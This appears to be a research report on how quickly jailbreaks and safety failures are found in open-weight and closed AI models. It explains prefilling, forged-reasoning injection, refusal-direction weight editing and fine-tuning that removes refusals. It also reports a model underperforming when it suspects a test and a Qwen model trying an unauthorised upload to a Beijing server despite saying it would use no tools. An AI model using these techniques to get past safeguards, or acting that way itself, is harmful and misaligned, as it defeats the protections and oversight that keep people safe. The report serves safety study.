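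By this method, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four subjects where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. FAR.AI found none for biology on either model. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claimed that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", which the technical results contradict. It also put the cost for Grok's weakest subject, cybersecurity, at $24, but under the second method cybersecurity was the most expensive of the four, at $206. The order of the models by cost is much more reliable than any single figure.

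The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit ($14,200 by the second method). With no finds, the formula would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI calculates as if the tested combinations had included about three universal jailbreaks, the most that a search with no finds is likely to have missed. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and again found nothing, the limit would have roughly doubled. The same $14,200 appears for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every subject, and for biology on the two weaker models, so it can't be used to tell which model is hardest to break.

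The biology results are also less reliable because human checks found that the automatic graders had missed 33% of real biology jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses were probably less even than that, since FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But some of the zeros may be due to the graders as much as to the safeguards.

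FAR.AI's prices are also for an attacker who already has its software, and they exclude the wages of whoever built it, so an outsider starting from scratch would pay more. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate. It also excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave explains that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

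### Investment or access?

FAR.AI's testing excluded adaptive attacks, which explains why it found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol although UK AISI had developed several, often within hours, before the model's release that same month. At $150 an hour, eight hours of expert work costs $1,200, far below FAR.AI's lower limit. UK AISI's testers could adapt each attempt and see how the safeguards reacted, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks without doing either. Adaptive attacks do not need privileged access. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated black-box method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

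It therefore matters who does the testing. In FAR.AI's test, the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to produce a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both sets succeeded against the same models and subjects, and their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI concluded that expertise had made attacks on known weak points more effective without uncovering different ones. Neither the expert's combinations nor the random ones found anything on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

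The target mattered more. The estimated cost of identical attacks differed more than a hundredfold between models, and the time the same team of testers needed differed 30-fold between subjects on one model. Refusals of plain requests do not explain the gap between models. When FAR.AI made each of 360 harmful requests ten times with no jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with one and Grok 4.5 with 15. The difference appeared under attack, where additional safeguards matter most. Anthropic had used its classifiers on a released model since May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defences since July 2025, so both had more than a year to find and repair weaknesses.

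Nobody has published what the companies spent, so "investment" is inferred from the safeguards they describe and the results they get. More spending does not always help in every subject. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects it found at least as many as on Grok 4.3.

No professional team has published a test in which some members had the weights of a closed model and others did not. The record shows that specialists can break, without the weights, every closed system they test, but not how much sooner they would have done so with them. Even if a team breaks an open-weight model in ten minutes, the weights may have saved no time, since UK AISI needed about ten minutes to break a closed model on subjects that the model's classifiers did not cover.

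## How quickly are failures found in open-weight models?

Outsiders often report a jailbreak of a new open-weight model within days of its release, and the work itself can take minutes. Testers have broken some closed models just as quickly, so speed alone doesn't show that publishing the weights helped. It also matters whether the testers examined the weights or only prompted the model, as any customer of a closed model could.

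### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. Nine days later, Zou and colleagues (2023) published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which they used gradients to calculate jailbreak text for Llama 2 and other open-weight models. That method needed the weights. In October, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) described removing the refusals from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and by July *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) described doing the same to a small version in a minute and to a large one in half an hour. These are publication dates. Hobbyists who share altered models may have been quicker, but few of them record when they started.

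DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and the model became famous within about a week. Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, got past the restrictions of DeepSeek's models with three techniques that researchers had recently described. The models gave guidance on stealing data, recording a victim's keystrokes and building improvised explosives. The testers needed little or no specialist knowledge, and all three techniques consist of prompts, so they don't require access to the weights.

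In *Illusory Safety* (2025), published by FAR.AI the following month, researchers fine-tuned a smaller model from the R1 family until it complied with harmful requests. They found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed models that customers could fine-tune through an API. Outsiders with grey-box access could therefore discover that fine-tuning undoes refusal training, so in that sense the finding on DeepSeek's model was a duplicate. A developer can close its fine-tuning service, but it cannot stop people from fine-tuning copies they have downloaded.

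### The OLMo bounty

In August 2024, the AI Village's bounty at DEF CON targeted OLMo, Ai2's fully open model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 hackers took part. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their submissions and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation.

This was a broader target than a jailbreak. If the documentation stated that OLMo refused a certain kind of request, for example, a participant could try to show that it often complied. The evidence would be a set of inputs and outputs, which an API also provides. Turnout was similar to that of Anthropic's public demo, where 339 people attacked a closed system, but the two events rewarded different things, so comparing their findings would not show what openness contributed.

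### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI ran a larger event a year later. On August 5, 2025, it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and opened a red-teaming challenge for the smaller one on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the prize fund was $500,000 and entries closed on August 26. Each entrant could report up to five distinct issues, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. The model needed only 16 GB of memory, so people could run it on an ordinary laptop, and several cloud companies also offered it.

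OpenAI was mainly looking for failures subtler than a forbidden answer. These included deception, hidden goals, sabotage and reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task. The judges, several of them from OpenAI, scored entries on how severe and broad the harm was, and on whether the issue was new and reproducible. OpenAI said that finding such flaws "benefits from thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles", which is a version of the many-eyes argument.

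Holistic AI (2025), which sells software for managing AI risks and was one of ten winners, says more than 600 teams entered the gpt-oss competition. Durner reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Each entrant could report up to five issues, so 600 entrants could have reported as many as 3,000, but neither account gives the actual number. Holistic AI received $50,000, and ten awards of that size would have used up the prize fund. Fifteen teams, including prize winners and honourable mentions, presented their work at a closing workshop in October.

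The accounts by Durner and Holistic AI describe three of the successful entries.

| Entry | What it found | How the attack worked | Use of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Ye and Jasmine C. | The model obeys invented policy reasoning that an attacker adds to a request | Prompting | Activations, to explain why the attack works |
| Nils Durner | Social framing gets past refusals, the model leaks documents that an application has given it, and it underperforms when it suspects a test | Prompting | None |
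| Holistic AI and University College London | An instruction slipped in when one agent delegates a task to another succeeds 67% of the time | Prompting inside a system of agents | None described |

All three attacks used text alone. Only Ye and his teammate used the weights, and they did so to explain a failure they could produce by prompting. Their attack also worked on OpenAI's closed o4-mini. Three entries out of more than 600 are too few to estimate how often participants used the weights, and the judges chose them partly for novelty.

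Holistic AI's press release describes the vulnerabilities it reports as "never before discoverable". The attack failed completely when the team tested gpt-oss-20b by itself, so a tester who only chatted with the model would have missed the vulnerability. The surrounding system of agents exposed it, and a tester could build such a system around a closed model's API too. The finding is therefore good evidence for testing models in realistic settings but weak evidence for publishing weights.

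The challenge also leaves the speed of discovery unclear. Entrants had three weeks, but the published accounts don't include how many hours they worked. Because the prizes were for new and reproducible findings, entrants had little reason to report a familiar jailbreak, even one they found early. Two days after the launch, Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, pointed out that OpenAI had asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about, and she wanted it to report which findings led to changes. Without a list of known flaws, nobody outside the judging panel can tell how many entries were duplicates.

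Before the release, OpenAI had run one test that needed the weights. It fine-tuned the models to make them as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and found that they still performed worse than its closed o3 model. The company could have run this test on a model it never intended to publish.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro reports times in hours, which are not available for the gpt-oss challenge. In *Security Stress Test*, published on May 11, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request, but the three attacks they then tried succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject.

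| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes | User prompt |
| A false claim to special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | User prompt and system prompt |
| A prefilled opening that treats the request as already approved | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | User prompt, system prompt and prefilling |

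The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API and never downloaded the model. Under the definitions used for closed models, two of the attacks were black-box and the one that used prefilling was grey-box. Every finding is therefore a duplicate, even though V4-Pro is an open-weight model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy under two elaborate attacks on its classifiers.

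The 15 minutes measures the reuse of a public flaw, not its discovery, as does the ten minutes that UK AISI needed for the weaker of its two closed models. Somebody had shared the V3.2 jailbreak on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The flaw had been found quickly, and DeepSeek could still have fixed it in the new model, but it had either not tried or not succeeded.

### GLM-5.2

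Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that very basic jailbreaks were enough to get help with hacking. In one example, the user claimed to be defending a company.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, seems to have reached a more favourable conclusion. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it sent the model 30 clearly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 also resisted all 31 public attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads.

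CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, without stating a malicious purpose. The model never refused, over as many as 300 messages. The two reports are therefore compatible. GLM-5.2 mostly refuses people who say they are criminals and helps people who don't, so claiming to be a defender barely counts as a jailbreak.

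SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public API. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI instead downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, and warned that results from Z.ai's API might differ, especially on safeguards. It only prompted the downloaded copy and did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound. CAISI finished the work on July 8, 22 days after the release, and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). SaferAI's result shows that testers could find the most important weakness, the lack of refusals on offensive tasks, without downloading the weights.

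### Mindgard and the Kimi models

Mint reports that in July 2026 Mindgard found it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Once jailbroken, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and suggested further ideas. Mindgard did not check whether the information would work.

Mindgard also believes that a hacker could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet. That suggests Mindgard was testing Moonshot's hosted service, since a downloaded copy would run on the attacker's own machine. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which draws on a BBC interview, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on September 12. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot replied only after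 the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot said its models refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. That may be true despite Mindgard's result, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but complied with nearly all of them under attack.

Outsiders could briefly test Kimi K3 before its weights were public, which is rare for an open-weight model. Moonshot made the model available on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, a deadline that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* says it met. On July 23, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. Testers found this failure within a week without the weights, so publishing them did not speed up its discovery.

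The weights did help with broader testing. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber evaluations. According to Import AI (2026), UK AISI intended to compare Kimi K3 with other models on 70 narrow cyber tasks once the weights were released. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran three sets of tests on a copy that it hosted itself. These tests mostly measure what a model can do. They could show that a known failure is more serious, but they are not a search for new ways past the safeguards.

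Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API first, on October 23, and published the weights on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. FAR.AI published its test on November 9, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers prefilled the start of its answer with the same short text each time.

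Models usually refuse in the first words of an answer. An attacker can prefill the answer by writing those words, and the model tends to continue in the same direction instead of refusing. Prefilling does not require examining the weights, and DeepSeek's API allowed it. The developer of a closed model can remove the function, but anyone who runs their own copy of a model always has it. Publishing the weights therefore makes the attack permanently available, which is different from helping people discover it.

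Moonshot had also tried to limit what a jailbreak of K3.1 Pro could yield. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training. On Moonshot's own benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar model trained without these measures. It still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody independent has checked the figures.

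### The releases side by side

The next table lists the earliest dated events in the sources for each release. A dash means the sources give no date, though the event may still have happened. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, the sources give only an approximate release date.

| Model and release of weights | Early jailbreak | Refusals removed | Early independent evaluation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
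| Llama 2, July 18, 2023 | July 27, 2023, Zou and colleagues | October 2023, Gade and colleagues | — | Weights |
| Llama 3, April 18, 2024 | — | July 2024, Volkov | — | Weights |
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | Early 2025, Palo Alto Networks | February 2025, on a smaller version, *Illusory Safety* | Early 2025, Palo Alto Networks | Prompts for the jailbreak, fine-tuning for the removal |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 5, 2025 | By August 26, 2025, challenge entrants | — | By August 26, 2025, challenge entrants | Prompts, plus activations in one entry |
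| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by May 2026 | By May 11, 2026, reused from V3.2 | — | May 11, 2026, FAR.AI | Developer's API |
| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | By June 25, 2026, reported by Axios | — | July 8, 2026, CAISI | Prompts for the jailbreak, a downloaded copy for the evaluation |
| Kimi K3, by July 27, 2026 | July 2026, Mindgard, on K3 Swarm | — | July 23, 2026, UK AISI and CAISI | Evaluation on a hosted model before the weights were public |
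| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | By September 29, 2026, Anthropic | By September 29, 2026, Anthropic | September 17, 2026, CAISI | Prompts, prefilling and altered weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4, 2026 | By November 9, 2026, FAR.AI | — | November 9, 2026, FAR.AI | Prefilling |

Eight of the nine models have a jailbreak with a known date, and only the attack on Llama 2 needed gradients. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model does require its weights. But researchers have known since 2023 that this works, so each new altered model mostly confirms an old finding.

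The time between a model's release and a reported jailbreak is a poor measure of how quickly failures are found. Reports on Llama 2 and GLM-5.2 both came nine days after release, but the Llama 2 report described a new method from academics and the GLM-5.2 report described a simple cover story. FAR.AI's attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes of work, but its publication date reflects when the researchers tested the model and finished writing. Nobody has published the number of people who tried and failed to jailbreak any of these models.

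### Weaker safeguards or more scrutiny?

People may find failures in open-weight models quickly because there are fewer safeguards to get past. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these models must depend mainly on safeguards inside the model. This explanation is simpler than the many-eyes argument, which would attribute quick discovery to the number of people looking.

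In Anthropic's first bounty, adding classifiers cut the success rate of participants' prompts from about 14% to 0.5%. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a tester would need about 7 attempts on average to break the model without classifiers and 200 to break it with them. Working at the same speed, the tester would break the unfiltered model about 28 times sooner. An open-weight model could therefore look much better scrutinised than a closed one even if both had the same number of testers.

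Some models have no relevant safeguard to defeat. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits, so a user could discover this failure with a single request and no jailbreak. The later GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai had delayed that model's release by two weeks for more safety testing.

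*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, in Tom's Hardware, gives success rates of 64% for a deceptive role-play and 92% for prefilling the model's reasoning. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove refusals, the model still refused 6% of requests. Success and refusal rates are not identical measures, but they suggest that a tester who could only prefill would have learned nearly as much about how easily the safeguards fail as one who edited the weights. Anthropic sells a competing product, and it compared a model with filters to one without. The comparison therefore confirms that layered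 safeguards work, but it doesn't show that open-weight models attract more testers.

Closed models also differ greatly from one another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed a more than hundredfold spread in costs, and Cisco measured success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 models for attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, and at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

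If openness itself made models easier to break, open-weight models should do worse than closed ones in the same tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models this way, using established jailbreaks. The figures are the percentage of answers that stayed safe under attack.

| Model | Weights | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
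| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 54.26% | 97.24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 46.39% | 68.34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 41.17% | 75.44% |
| Qwen3-VL | Open | 33.42% | 78.89% |
| Doubao 1.8 | Closed | 31.43% | 58.68% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL came fourth of five on text and second when the attacks included images. One open-weight model cannot represent all of them, but its middle ranking is consistent with results depending on how much each developer invests in safeguards. Ma and colleagues used black-box attacks on text, so the text ranking does not reflect any extra damage that an attacker with the weights could do.

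The number of people who can study the weights is also smaller than the number who can download them. A laptop can run gpt-oss-20b, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and CAISI had to rent data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Most people who want to test the largest open-weight models will use somebody else's server, where they have roughly the same access as a closed model's customers. The extra scrutiny from publishing those models' weights therefore comes mainly from governments, companies and well-funded laboratories.

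Scrutiny could still push developers to improve their next model, though this effect is slower. The Chinese company Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than earlier versions and approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argued that open weights give independent researchers more to examine. He may be right, but the old jailbreak worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so developers don't always fix publicly known failures in the next model. The article also doesn't link the later improvement to any particular outside report.

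To separate the two explanations, the same testers would have to test one open-weight model with and without an outside filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close by comparing Moonshot's hosted version, which had a filter, with the official weights on another company's servers, which had none. But reasoning mode was on only in the hosted version, so a difference between the two could come from either the filter or reasoning mode.

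## Which findings needed the weights?

Most early jailbreaks of open-weight models came from prompting, so the weights can have mattered only for a smaller set of results. A finding needed the weights if no lesser access would have produced it. Finding a failure and explaining it may require different levels of access.

### Forged reasoning

Charles Ye and his teammate's entry in OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge described a jailbreak and explained why it worked. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they normally act on its conclusions without checking them again. The entrants wrote an ordinary user message that imitated this thinking and gave an invented reason why the request was allowed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested the attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) without using the weights, in a single message and with no retries.

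In a test of 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% on the two gpt-oss models and the closed o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on three closed GPT-5 models. An OpenAI customer could therefore have found the flaw without gpt-oss.

Kuo and colleagues had already found something similar in a paper that appeared in February 2025, six months before the gpt-oss challenge opened. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since expanded), they fed altered reasoning back to several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2%.

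Ye and colleagues also learned a good deal about the cause from prompting. When they rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style but made the argument absurd, for example by permitting the request because the user was wearing a green shirt, the attack worked about as well as before. The style therefore mattered far more than the argument, but these tests could not show whether the models processed the forged text as their own reasoning, or as the user's text and followed it anyway.

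The researchers needed activations to decide between those explanations. A chat model receives one stream of text in which special markers show who is speaking, such as the user, an outside tool or the model itself. The researchers put identical copies of web passages inside each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which marker surrounded the text. Because the copies were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. On average, the probe gave the forged reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own thinking, compared with 68% for the model's real thinking and 29% for the rewritten forgeries.

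The probe's score also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. Part of that rise reflects the difference in success rate between the original forgeries and the rewritten ones (61% and 10%), because the 626 attempts include both. In a separate, more convincing test, the researchers hid a command in a web page 1,000 times, varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probe's score for "user" increased. The relationship held even among versions that made the same claim about who was speaking.

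So prompting was enough to find the flaw, and Ye and colleagues used activations to explain it. Nobody has published whether the attack or the activation check came first. According to Durner, the contest entry already included the check, and a longer write-up by Ye and colleagues presents the probe before the attack. Even if the probe gave them the idea, the attack needed only text. Their explanation rests on four open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They assume it also applies to o4-mini and GPT-5, whose activations they could not read.

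*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes a second attack that follows the same pattern. The attack pads harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, and it succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet). The researchers then examined model internals and found that the padding drew attention away from the harmful words and weakened an internal safety check.

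### The refusal direction

The best-known result to come from the weights is about refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers gave every model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and the difference between the average positions of the two sets gave them a direction in that space.

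Suppose a space has only two dimensions, and harmful requests average (5, 2) while harmless ones average (1, 2). The direction runs along the first axis. Erasing it sets the first number to zero everywhere, so both averages become (0, 2). The model keeps the information in the second number but loses the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

After this erasure, the real models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. They then made the erasure permanent by editing the weights, which took no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. The "abliterated" models on Hugging Face generally come from edits of this kind.

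Arditi and colleagues also compared the edit with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests. One of those jailbreaks was PAIR, a black-box method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Plain request | PAIR | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
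| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.0% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.0% | 58.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8.5% | 54.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the Qwen models, black-box rewriting already worked on more than half of the requests, so the weights weren't needed to learn that their refusals were weak. On the larger Llama 2, PAIR did slightly better than the edit with Meta's default system prompt in place. When the researchers removed that prompt, which anyone with a downloaded copy can do, the edit's success rate rose far above the one PAIR had reached with the prompt. They did not run PAIR without it, so the last column has no black-box figure for comparison.

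The explanation did need the weights, because no closed product lets customers read or change activations. Later work, also using model internals, has corrected it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", and may keep the first signal even when a jailbreak suppresses the second.

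*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. The model wrongly answered fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The 2024 claim is therefore fairly accurate about how to switch refusals on and off, but less accurate about how the model represents them.

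### The first words of an answer

Prefilling exploits models' tendency to refuse in their first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced this tendency to safety training by comparing chat models with versions from before that training. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed, using the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens, where *p* is the chat model's probability and *q* the earlier version's.

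Suppose, to simplify, that a model can begin its answer to a harmful request only by refusing or complying. If the chat model refuses with probability 0.99 and the version before safety training with probability 0.10, the divergence between them is 0.99 × ln(9.9) + 0.01 × ln(0.011), or about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the two versions might give the same next word probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, for a divergence of about 0.005. Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where safety training had changed the first few tokens a lot and the later ones very little. Once an attacker has supplied the opening, the chat model therefore behaves much like the version before safety training.

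Prefilling does not require access to the model's internals, as FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*, a study of the gpt-oss models, covers a related attack that replaces the model's reasoning with the attacker's own. The researchers class it as grey-box because it requires control over individual tokens but not access to gradients. Forged reasoning, by contrast, is sent in a normal user message, so it works on services that don't let users write any of the model's turn.

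It is harder to say whether the explanation needed the weights. Qi, Panda and colleagues used probabilities, which are outputs, so an API could have supplied everything for the basic comparison if it included the version of the model from before safety training and the probability of every possible token. No leading closed developer offers such an API, and providers that show probabilities usually show only a handful. In practice the researchers needed downloadable models.

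### Fine-tuning and what it brings out

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API, for less than $0.20, undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. Gade and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals in the same month, but the general discovery that fine-tuning cheaply undoes refusal training did not depend on Llama 2's release.

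Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) also used a fine-tuning API, with a stranger result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set, while the unmodified GPT-4o never did. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The researchers saw the same behaviour, more weakly, in open-weight models.

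Later work investigated the cause of emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features inside GPT-4o, resembling a "bad character", that controlled the behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found an internal direction in open-weight models that they could remove to reduce it (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*). OpenAI could study GPT-4o without releasing its weights, but outside researchers needed models whose internals they could access. Without such models, the only account of the cause would have come from the company selling GPT-4o.

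OpenAI's own worst-case test of gpt-oss went further than any of these. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. The researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them, with access to web browsing, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

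The fine-tuned models did not match OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both subjects. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, and in the 2026 conference version they concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited. OpenAI was judging its own product, but others can repeat the experiments because the weights are public.

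This test needed full control over training, which fine-tuning services don't normally give customers, but OpenAI had that control before it published anything.

### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported a failure that nobody had tried to provoke. Cohere had asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then inventoried the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet connection.

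CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* adds that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts. Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its models to governments that might now be warier of Chinese models.

Cohere probably could have made the finding without hosting the model itself. When a model used through an API works as an agent, it typically sends each command as text, and the customer's own software runs it. If Cohere had used Alibaba's API with the same sandbox, the upload command would have appeared in the same logs. None of the accounts describes any use of gradients or activations.

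Running a private copy would have made it easier to test at volume. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a tester would need about 69,000 actions for an even chance of seeing the behaviour once, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance. That many actions cost money on any system, but a self-hosted model has no rate limits and no provider who might suspend the account. The finding matters because companies run open-weight models on their own machines partly to keep their data there.

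Cohere then looked for the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it write the rest. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that some completions contained addresses of Alibaba servers in China. This is a form of prefilling, so it needs grey-box access at most. Critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. They thought the behaviour more likely came from training in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without any such prompting, and released its raw logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who went through the logs accepted that Qwen invents suspicious addresses but found no sign of a backdoor or deliberate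 concealment.

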